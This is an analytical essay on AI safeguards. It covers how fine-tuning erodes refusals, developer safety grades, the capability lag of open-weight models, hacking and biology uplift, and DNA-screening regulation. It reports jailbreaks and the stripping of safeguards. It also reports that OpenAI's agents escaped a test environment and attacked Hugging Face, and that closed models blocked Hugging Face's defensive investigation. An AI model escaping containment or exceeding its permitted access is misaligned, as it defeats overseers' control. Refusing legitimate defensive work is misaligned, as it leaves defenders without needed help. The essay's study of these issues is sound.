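In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can erode safeguards. They took models that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned them on commonly used data with nothing harmful in it. The models became more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Later researchers have repeated the result with other data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned two models, each with about 7 billion weights, on school mathematics problems, on judging whether text was positive or negative, and on computer code. After each kind of training, harmful requests succeeded more often, even when the data contained no harmful examples. Adding some harmful examples increased the success rate further.

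One explanation, which *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) draws from earlier research, is that safety training changes a model only superficially. A model learns most of what it knows in its original training on vast amounts of text, before anyone teaches it to refuse anything, and it can easily revert to that earlier behavior. The paper also notes that developers can screen fine-tuning data for harmful examples, but that the harmless examples that weaken safeguards usually get through. This is also a problem for closed models whose developers let customers fine-tune them.

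Fine-tuning does not always weaken a model's safeguards. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medically fine-tuned models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models broke safety rules less often than their counterparts. On average, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Within one model family, the smaller medical model was less safe than its counterpart and the larger one was safer.

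The type of data may explain part of this variation. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites research in which some harmless examples did more damage than others. Some developers of medical models may also have been more careful than the experimenters, who were testing what happens when nobody takes precautions. And in TamperBench, well-meaning changes did much less harm on average than deliberate tampering.

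Even so, a weak effect could matter because fine-tuning is so common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that fine-tuned versions of other models make up 21% of downloads from Hugging Face. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports about 2,700 versions that other people had derived from just four small models. A business can deploy one of these versions without repeating the original safety training, and it may not know that this is needed.

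Nobody knows how many of the 2,700 have weaker safeguards than the models they came from. The researchers studied only three or four versions of each model, and they preferred ones with good documentation, whose makers may be unusually conscientious. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that safety scores become less stable after fine-tuning, so a business that tests its own version only once can also get a misleading result.

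Accidental erosion is probably more widespread than deliberate removal, but it is less dangerous. If a customer-service model becomes slightly more likely to discuss explosives, customers will still rarely ask about them. The greater risk may be to ordinary users in distress, who could get harmful advice from a system that its owner believes is safe.

### Developers that leave safeguards out

Some developers never add safeguards to their models. The broadest comparison of developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas.

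The area closest to built-in safeguards, "current harms", covers the models' scores on safety tests and whether their safeguards can survive fine-tuning, but also privacy, watermarks, past incidents and military work. The table lists each company's grade in this area beside the model weights it had published by November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute last reported this for each company.

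| Company | Weights published by November 2025 | Current harms | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Less advanced models | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | Less advanced models | C | C |
| Meta | Leading model | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | Leading model | C− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Less advanced models | C− | D− |
| xAI | An older model | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Leading models | D− | F |
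| Mistral | Not assessed | F | F |

Seven of the eight companies in the 2025 comparison had published weights, and the institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in any of them. Such safeguards have worked poorly so far, so their absence isn't simply negligence. The Irish Times reports that one of the seven, OpenAI, did filter dangerous material out of the training data for its open-weight models.

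The grades are less objective than they look, because a company that explains its precautions will get more credit than one that doesn't. The five companies that answered the institute's questionnaire took the top five places, though they may well be the safest. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing models. Mistral publishes open-weight models, so it can't earn credit for safeguards that work only while a company keeps the weights private. That is a reasonable complaint about the fairness of the grades, but people who download the models still don't get those safeguards.

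The differences between companies are still too large for questionnaires alone to explain. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and the company fell from fourth place to seventh in half a year. They also criticised the leaders. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous, and some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Developers in the racing models behave the same way, although a promise to pause is a policy, not a built-in safeguard.

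xAI had already shown what can happen when a popular service has weak safeguards. In early 2026 people used its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexually explicit images of others without their consent. California opened an investigation on 14 January, and nine days later 35 attorneys general demanded that the company do more to stop it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

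Grok is a closed model, and its users made their requests through the ordinary service, without having to alter any weights or find a copy that somebody else had altered. The developer of a closed model can block such requests, but it has to choose to do so. The scandal also involved ordinary members of the public on a popular service, whereas somebody who wants an altered open-weight model at least has to look for one.

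On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, a company with much better grades, over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and he counts the attack as one of 80 known incidents, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

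No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls and more isolated places to test its agents. In *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a company spokesperson told the Associated Press that OpenAI had since published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. He said the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

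The suit is mainly about containment and monitoring around the models, which are not strictly built-in safeguards. But it also concerns a developer's conduct before release, when nobody outside the company could have added a missing precaution. OpenAI's reply may be a fair defence in court. If it is accurate, though, the other leading developers have the same problem, and a model without its safeguards can do damage before anyone can download it.

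## Can defenders keep up with systems that have no safeguards?

The harm a system without safeguards can do depends partly on how long defenders have had to prepare for it. The leading AI developers put safeguards on their best models, so a dangerous new ability usually appears first in a guarded system. Later, an equally capable system appears that has no safeguards, or whose safeguards anyone can remove. Defenders can use the time in between to prepare.

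Suppose the lag is eight months. A bank that needs two months to fix the software flaws a new model could exploit will finish with six months to spare. Health agencies that need two years to develop and distribute a vaccine will finish 16 months too late.

| Time defenders need | 8-month lag | 4-month lag | 2-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Ready 6 months early | Ready 2 months early | Ready just in time |
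| 6 months | Ready 2 months early | Exposed for 2 months | Exposed for 4 months |
| 2 years | Exposed for 16 months | Exposed for 20 months | Exposed for 22 months |

A shorter lag matters most to defenders who would otherwise have been ready just in time, because those who need two years would have been late anyway.

If AI keeps improving, the exposure doesn't end after 16 months either. When the lag is eight months and defence takes two years, attackers always have unguarded access to abilities that first appeared between eight and 24 months ago, and defenders are not yet ready for any of them. Only a longer lag or a faster defence would shrink that window.

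For AI, removing the safeguards adds almost nothing to the lag. The Financial Times removed them from one of Meta's models in less than ten minutes. The lag is therefore roughly the time until somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. If a thief published the weights of a leading closed model, the lag for that model would be close to zero.

### The lag in late 2026

Several groups measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by asking how long ago a closed model first did as well as today's best open-weight model. The research group Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests, and collects the results in *Open-weight models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses its own set of tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), focuses on hacking.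 Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) describes Epoch AI's separate index for hacking.

Two of the figures below come from news reports. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) gives the US government's estimate for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A Japanese summary, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), describes a tracker that the AI engineer Sebastian Raschka keeps.

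| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the best | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| US government, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
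| Raschka, in HeadTopics | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 2 months |

The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The analysis is older than most of the results in the table, but its comparison is a good reason to distrust the shortest figures. Developers can train their models on material that resembles a public test, and the questions may end up in the training data.

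A model can also be close behind in one ability and far behind in another. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at programming the visible parts of websites. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models at hacking. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off.

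One part of the joint test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The most serious result is an exploit that lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The American models produced such exploits for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 produced none.

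That lead did not last long. In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, and Anthropic tested it on the same 41 flaws, with ten attempts at each. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of the 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. On this one test, an open-weight model had almost caught up with Mythos Preview in about four months.

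AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025. A reasonable estimate of the lag at the end of 2026 is about six months for hacking and somewhat less for general ability, so defenders probably have less time than before.

Most people who download the best open-weight models can't run them, though. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026) describes a Mozilla report that recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3. The best open-weight model that fits on a single such chip scored 23 points below the leader on a common index. The lag is therefore longer for a lone attacker with a home computer than for a government or a criminal group that can rent a data centre.

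### What keeps the lag short

Reaching a given level of ability gets cheaper as training methods and chips improve, so a company can match a competitor's earlier model for much less than the competitor spent. The same progress lets smaller models reach that level. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched models that had led the field a year earlier or less.

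Distillation helps followers too, although Amodei thinks they can't fully catch up with the leaders this way. The leaders can't easily widen the gap by moving faster, because each better model they offer to the public also gives followers better answers to train on.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so poor at hacking. This would make sense if the safeguards on the leading models block most of the answers a rival would need to copy. Rivals would then take longer to catch up in the abilities that closed models' safeguards cover, a benefit that supporters of these safeguards seldom mention. But this is only a possible explanation, and GLM-5.3's results a month later suggest that any such delay is short.

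The supply of chips affects both the training of large models and the number of copies people can run afterwards, which is why Amodei puts export controls first among his proposals. The Trump administration has also considered action against distillation. In July, CNA reported that the administration was weighing sanctions on Chinese developers over the alleged theft of American technology.

Finally, the developer decides whether and when to publish. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while approved security partners tested the model. Two weeks is short compared with the lag, but a developer could wait longer with very little harm to defenders, who could use the model in the meantime.

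Mozilla's report estimates that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in roughly a year. Developers who depend on distillation seem unlikely to catch up, since they would run out of better models to copy. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

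### What an unguarded model adds

A short lag is dangerous only if the unguarded model lets people do harm they could not have done without it. This extra harm is the model's marginal risk. A model's alarming answers are weak evidence of marginal risk. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard got an earlier Kimi model to produce instructions for bombs and nerve agents, but a reader would still have to check whether the instructions are correct and then carry them out.

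OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk directly before it published gpt-oss. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how its researchers played the part of a capable attacker. They trained the model further to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and computer security, rather than only checking whether the safeguards held. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For computer security, they trained it to solve hacking puzzles with programming tools.

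Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both fields. gpt-oss may have been slightly better at biology than the open-weight models already available, but not by enough to make a substantial difference. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This is a good method for open-weight models because it measures how much worse off the world would be after the release, which is what matters.

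However, small increases can add up. Suppose each new open-weight model is 10% more useful to an attacker than the best one before it, and its developer considers 10% acceptable. After eight releases, an attacker would have more than twice as much help as at the start, though no single release made a big difference. Comparing each model with a fixed level of danger avoids this problem, and OpenAI's comparison with o3 partly did this.

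Anthropic ran a similar test on GLM-5.3, a 2026 release. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against guarded Claude models. They also made a version that refused less, and Kumari reports that it could still do most of its normal work.

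In one session with a skilled user, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. A smaller version of the model turned two known flaws into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of a person's attention and at a cost of $20.40.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it and could have stopped the release, whereas Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 more than a month after Z.ai had launched it. The two companies also had opposite interests, since OpenAI wanted to publish gpt-oss and Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. Still, other evaluators broadly agree with Anthropic. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, and The Straits Times reports that the security firm Irregular saw it complete three of 13 complex simulated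 attacks without refusing any. In a separate and slightly different test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten.

Biology is harder to test, because a model can't do laboratory work itself and researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a test that came as close as is reasonably possible, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

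This trial is better evidence than any written exam of what happens when a beginner tries to follow a model's advice in the lab. It suggests that lack of practical skill was still a serious obstacle in 2025, whatever the models knew. But a trial of this size can miss a moderate effect. If 153 people were split into two equal groups, and AI help raised the success rate from 25% to 35%, the difference would fail to reach statistical significance nearly three times out of four.

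The trial is also weak evidence about later models, because the best ones have improved a great deal since mid-2025 and open-weight models are now well past the level the best ones had reached then. It doesn't apply to people with laboratory training either. The scientists whose accounts Anthropic banned already knew how to do experiments, and used Claude mainly to plan and write. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would be expensive, but it would show whether the obstacle is still there.

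### Computer security

Safeguards can hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, closed models including Claude Opus and Claude Fable blocked its work, according to CBS News, and the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) identifies that model as GLM-5.2.

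CAISI had criticised GLM-5.2 because its safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. That weakness was what made it useful to Hugging Face.

The episode is probably the best single argument for the July letter in favour of open weights, but it is an equally good argument for giving defenders faster access to models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic already offered one such version, Mythos 5, to approved defenders. If Hugging Face could have got approval in advance, or within an hour of discovering the attack, it might not have needed an open-weight model. However, approval schemes tend to favour large organisations with time to apply, while an attacker can choose any victim.

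Approved defenders have made good use of the lag. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations before anyone had an unguarded equivalent, and Fasano and colleagues credit them with finding more than 10,000 flaws in important software. This is the right approach under the two-times calculation, because a capable model finds a flaw in hours or days, far less than half a year.

After a flaw is found, somebody has to write a fix, publish it and get everyone to install it, and attackers can use the published fix to locate the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users could get the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Users now need updates within days of a fix appearing, but a hospital may take years to replace old equipment.

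The damage open-weight models can do in the meantime depends on the target. In the UK AISI and CAISI test, Kimi K3 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, and an attacker can try again. At that rate, ten more attempts would have about a 65% chance of at least one success.

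Trying again is also cheap. AISI estimated that a long attempt on this network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the cheapest model was also by far the least capable. Real networks should be harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders and no alarms. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

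A commentator in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concludes that dangerous models cannot be kept from bad actors, and that governments should concentrate on better security for a time when everyone has something like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. The recommendation is sound, though the premise is too strong. Such a model does not yet run on a desktop, and each month that bad actors go without one lets more organisations install their updates. Defenders have the best chance of keeping up in computer security, because they can use the same models as attackers to look for the same flaws, and a fix takes almost no effort to copy.

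### Biology

Amodei doubts that defenders can keep up in biology. In his July 2026 post for Anthropic, he argued that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, whereas defending against it would take years even in the best case. His example was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines, which moved extraordinarily fast for medicine but far more slowly than the virus spread.

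AI could speed up research for both sides and still leave defenders worse off. In an invented example, attacker and defender each need six months of research. The attacker then needs one month for production, while the defender needs 18 months to test, manufacture and deliver a vaccine. If AI makes research ten times faster but the other steps take as long as before, the attacker's total falls from seven months to 1.6 and the defender's from 24 months to 18.6. The attacker goes from being about three times as fast as the defender to more than eleven times as fast.

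The signatories of the July letter argued that defenders generally need models as capable as the attackers'. This is convincing in computer security, where the model can do much of the defending. It is less convincing in biology, where defenders also need things a model can't provide, such as vaccine factories. Amodei did not claim to know which side would benefit more, and wanted tests before release to settle the question.

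A better reply is that the attack may not be quick. Hong and colleagues' trial supports this, and so does the failure of well-funded groups such as Aum Shinrikyo to do what they intended. Nobody has used an AI model to make a pandemic virus, so both the speed of the attack and the help a model would give are estimates. But this reply gets weaker each time models improve, and it provides little evidence about trained biologists.

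Defenders can also start before an attack by stockpiling masks, improving ventilation, watching for unusual outbreaks and keeping spare factories ready, even though they can't make a vaccine against an unknown virus. Like the sewers and quarantine that Brown and Duguid mentioned, these measures also work against natural diseases, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes. Defenders then do most of their work before the lag begins. Preparing early seems to be the most reliable answer to Amodei, although it depends on governments paying for protection against something that hasn't happened.

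The lag is less certain in biology. The estimates in the table are for general ability or hacking, and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields. Safeguards are also uneven. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI used for comparison. If the lag in biology is about half a year, a defence that takes two years and starts only when the danger appears will be about 18 months late.

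### Replicators

Replicators would combine the worst features of both fields, because they could spread like a disease and people could redesign them like software. Drexler originally warned that tough artificial bacteria might reduce the biosphere to dust within days. At that speed, a defence begun after their release would not be ready in time.

A free-living replicator should take a long time to develop, though. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes a list of five abilities that such a machine would need to fit into one tiny package: moving through the environment, protecting itself with a shell, carrying its own plans and computer, turning random chemicals into usable ones, and building copies. The small machines inside a nanofactory would have only the last ability.

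This makes the lag much longer than it is for AI. Someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model has an unguarded model of nearly the same ability within minutes, while someone who did the same to a nanofactory would still have to invent the other four abilities. Safeguards by absence therefore give defenders a long delay between the safe system and the dangerous one, which safeguards by blocking do not.

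Freitas had also studied what would happen after a release. His 2000 paper *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* argued that replicators can't be both fast and hard to notice, because breaking down living matter and rebuilding it releases heat. He estimated that replicators slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would take around 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would run hotter and be detected sooner.

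Early detection would be essential because replicators can multiply exponentially. If a replicator's numbers double every day, only ten days remain once it has consumed a thousandth of what it can reach. Instruments a thousand times as sensitive would give 20 days' warning, still far too little time to design a countermeasure from nothing. Freitas therefore recommended placing defences in advance as well as monitoring. He concluded that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take considerable effort to develop and deploy.

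In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle compared defences against nanotechnology accidents with those against fire. A kitchen extinguisher can put out a burning pan, and sprinklers can put out a burning hotel room. If those fail, the fire brigade comes, and aircraft drop chemicals on forest fires. Freitas and Merkle expected the response to nanotechnology accidents to be just as extensive and effective, and pointed out that firefighting equipment also works against arson.

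They also drew confidence from humanity's thousands of years of experience with living replicators such as insects, horses and bacteria, which people have on the whole managed successfully. They expected the defences against harmful organisms to have mechanical counterparts.

Both comparisons offer encouraging examples of defences that might work, but they leave out how people developed those defences. Cities built fire brigades after many fires, each of which left most of the world standing. People also evolved alongside bacteria, yet plague and smallpox still killed enormous numbers of them before they learned to control these diseases. With a replicator that could consume the biosphere, people might have no chance to learn from earlier failures.

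Joy objected that a global shield would itself be dangerous. Freitas and Merkle replied that a ban on research would be worse, because it would mainly stop the responsible people who would have built the defences. By 2003 Joy had moved closer to their view and said that the "good guys" should get a head start. Anthropic followed the same policy when it gave Mythos Preview to defenders first.

Some of the people who create a threat may even want defenders to have a head start. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes computer virus writers who sent each new virus to antivirus companies before anyone released it. Others published their viruses, and teenagers who had little idea how they worked released them. Freitas and Merkle feared that hobbyists might one day treat replicators the same way.

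### Predictions about the first major attack

The disagreement about defenders is hard to settle because the event that would settle it has not happened. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three others, tries to make the disagreement testable. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack by terrorists using AI. It describes two hypothetical attacks and makes nine predictions about how the first real one may occur, each specific enough to be proved wrong.

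Writing predictions down in advance is valuable here because people could otherwise take almost any attack as confirming what they already believed. Opponents of open weights would blame the model's publication, and supporters would blame defenders' lack of good models.

After a real attack, the kind of model the terrorists used would be especially informative. If they used a closed model through its ordinary service, the safeguards or the monitoring must have failed, and keeping the weights private would not have prevented the attack. If they used an altered open-weight model, investigators could check how long before the attack a closed model first had the same ability. A gap of a few months would suggest that no one had enough time to prepare, while a gap of three years would suggest that defenders had enough time and did not use it.

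## Can developers and users be made to keep safeguards?

The engineers who designed safeguards for replicators also considered how to make people use them. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* called for insurance discounts for developers who complied, exclusion from markets for those who refused, and legal liability for misuse, whether accidental or deliberate, with criminal prosecution where appropriate. Later versions might add laboratory certificates, random inspections and stiff penalties. The guidelines acknowledged that enforcement would be imperfect, but suggested that unpredictable inspections and swift, predictable penalties might work better than the alternatives.

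Whether a penalty deters a developer depends on how much the developer saves by leaving the safeguard out. If omitting it saves $2 million a year and inspectors visit one developer in ten each year, the fine has to exceed $20 million to outweigh the savings on average. A developer with only $5 million can't pay that, and its expected loss is at most $500,000 a year, so it still gains by omitting the safeguard. Compulsory insurance, which Joy suggested, partly solves this problem because the insurer has the money to pay and a reason to inspect. But no insurer could pay for a ruined biosphere, and someone who plans to cause a disaster won't buy insurance.

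The guidelines also warned that overly strict rules would drive research underground and deprive the countries that obeyed them of the medical and economic benefits. They therefore favoured the minimum necessary law. Anyone could have the products of nanotechnology, except those that threatened global security, but only people who had agreed to the guidelines would get the machinery for developing new ones. This distinction is sensible for nanotechnology, but it doesn't work for an open-weight model, because the model people download as a product is also what they alter to make new ones.

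### Screening DNA orders

The most relevant precedent comes from biology, where companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send them. The companies can compare each sequence with those of known pathogens, check who the customer is, and refuse the order. Someone who gets a design for a virus from an AI model still has to turn it into physical DNA, so these companies are a chokepoint, a scarce service that many users must go through.

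*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when scientists showed they could make poliovirus from its published sequence and purchased DNA. Some companies were already starting to screen orders voluntarily, but many were not. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* invented a company and ordered a piece of the smallpox genome, 78 letters out of about 185,000, for delivery to a house in London. Seven companies formed a consortium that summer to agree on common practices, partly because they wanted sensible rules in place before anything bad happened.

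Screening was expensive because human experts had to examine suspicious matches, and the price of DNA was falling. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a fully automated check that would be faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected that it was weaker than what many companies already did, and the two manufacturers withdrew the proposal within a few months. Companies could easily have begun competing to cut costs by weakening their screening, but the industry prevented this without a law. However, nobody could make the remaining companies screen.

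The US government issued voluntary guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders in 2010. *Competitive Compliance* (February 2026), from the American policy group ARI, cited an expert estimate that 20% of orders still went unscreened. A malicious buyer's chance of being checked may be lower than 80%, because the buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Suppliers that do screen can also screen poorly. When researchers at MIT ordered parts of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, 36 shipped them.

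On 5 November 2026 the US government adopted a stricter policy on synthetic DNA. Life scientists with federal funding will have to buy it from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years, and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the suppliers and their screening systems rather than rely on the suppliers' assurances.

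Violations can lead to an immediate loss of funding and a ban on new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, which gives the university a strong reason to supervise its laboratories. This applies the Foresight Institute's idea of excluding people who refuse to cooperate, in this case from funding that most American life scientists depend on.

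The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, where no outside supplier sees the order. New machines will have to refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use. In effect, the government is requiring manufacturers to build in a safeguard by dependence. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026) reports an objection from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University that the many machines already in use are exempt. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace these machines, but doesn't require it.

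The largest gap is that the policy doesn't apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that also serve customers the policy covers may well screen everyone, since running two systems is inconvenient, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI notes that the policy's own preamble cites the problem of responsible firms having to compete with those that skip safeguards. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, welcomed the policy but told *Science* that the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves a weakness. NIST also has a lot of work to do in a short time and no guarantee of funding.

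A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would close the gap in the private sector. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, it would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen orders, backed by audits and simulated attacks. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law for the whole market, which makes sense because they already pay for screening. In June 2026 Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined biologists and security experts in an open letter calling for compulsory screening.

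A national screening law wouldn't cover foreign suppliers. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of the world's DNA suppliers at about 34%, and warns that a single lax supplier can defeat the system for everyone. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is somewhat more hopeful, because suppliers that want American customers may adopt American standards without a treaty. That should bring in most of the large exporters, but not a supplier with enough customers at home, which is why ChinaTalk wants the two governments to discuss screening directly. Screening is an easy subject for such talks because it is narrow, fairly easy to verify and places almost no burden on AI developers.

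### Copiers, diesel cars and drones

A group of central banks developed a system that recognises protected banknotes and prevents computers and imaging software from copying them. Several leading manufacturers voluntarily built it into their products. They gave up very little, because hardly any honest customer needs a perfect copy of a banknote. A serious counterfeiter can still use a printing press or old software, but the system stops a teenager with a good scanner, and central banks can tolerate a small number of forgeries.

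Emissions controls on cars were compulsory, but Volkswagen evaded them with software that detected official laboratory tests and turned its diesel cars' pollution controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Regulators had tested and approved the cars, and the cheating came to light because researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from a few of them while driving. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

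The leading drone manufacturer, the Chinese company DJI, openly removed a safeguard. For years it had built in geofencing, which used a drone's location to keep it out of restricted airspace, such as the area around an airport. American law didn't require this, so DJI was free to drop it. In January 2025 DJI replaced the blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss, and said that the pilot should be responsible for the decision. The change removed the safeguard from most new flights.

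| Safeguard | Who installs it | Makers | How others can discover evasion | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | DNA suppliers | Dozens | Test orders | Conditions on federal research money |
| Banknote recognition | Makers of copiers and imaging software | A few large ones | Forged notes | Voluntary adoption |
| Emissions controls | Car makers | Dozens | Measurements on the road | Billions in penalties for Volkswagen |
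| Drone geofencing | Drone makers | One dominant company | Flights in restricted airspace | DJI replaced blocks with warnings |

These cases suggest that a required safeguard is most likely to last when few companies make the product, outsiders can check it under realistic conditions, and people trying to evade it need something they can't easily get elsewhere. It also helps if honest customers don't mind the safeguard. Volkswagen drivers didn't object to clean exhaust, but they liked the performance and fuel economy of cars with the emissions controls turned down.

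Banknote recognition, emissions controls and geofencing can be useful without stopping everybody. A city can tolerate a few dirty cars, and a central bank can tolerate a few forged notes. But one successful order for a pandemic virus could be a catastrophe. A safeguard that stops only careless people and competitors may be enough for many AI harms, but not for a model that could help someone make such a virus.

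### Laws for AI developers

Few companies can train a leading AI model, so governments know whom to regulate. The European Union has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale or order its recall. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, which is probably more than it would save by skipping a classifier.

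The Commission accepts a voluntary code of practice as one way to show compliance. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the code calls for developers of both open and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release. Because developers of open-weight models can't easily monitor misuse afterwards, the code encourages them to concentrate on safeguards, documentation and warnings to the people who will build on the model. Mistral reportedly committed to the code in 2025 and came last in the Future of Life Institute's safety index a year later. The index and the code measure different things, but signing the code is not enough to earn a good rating from outside reviewers.

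The Commission's power to recall a model is useful mainly for closed models, because a recall can't remove copies of published weights that people have already downloaded.

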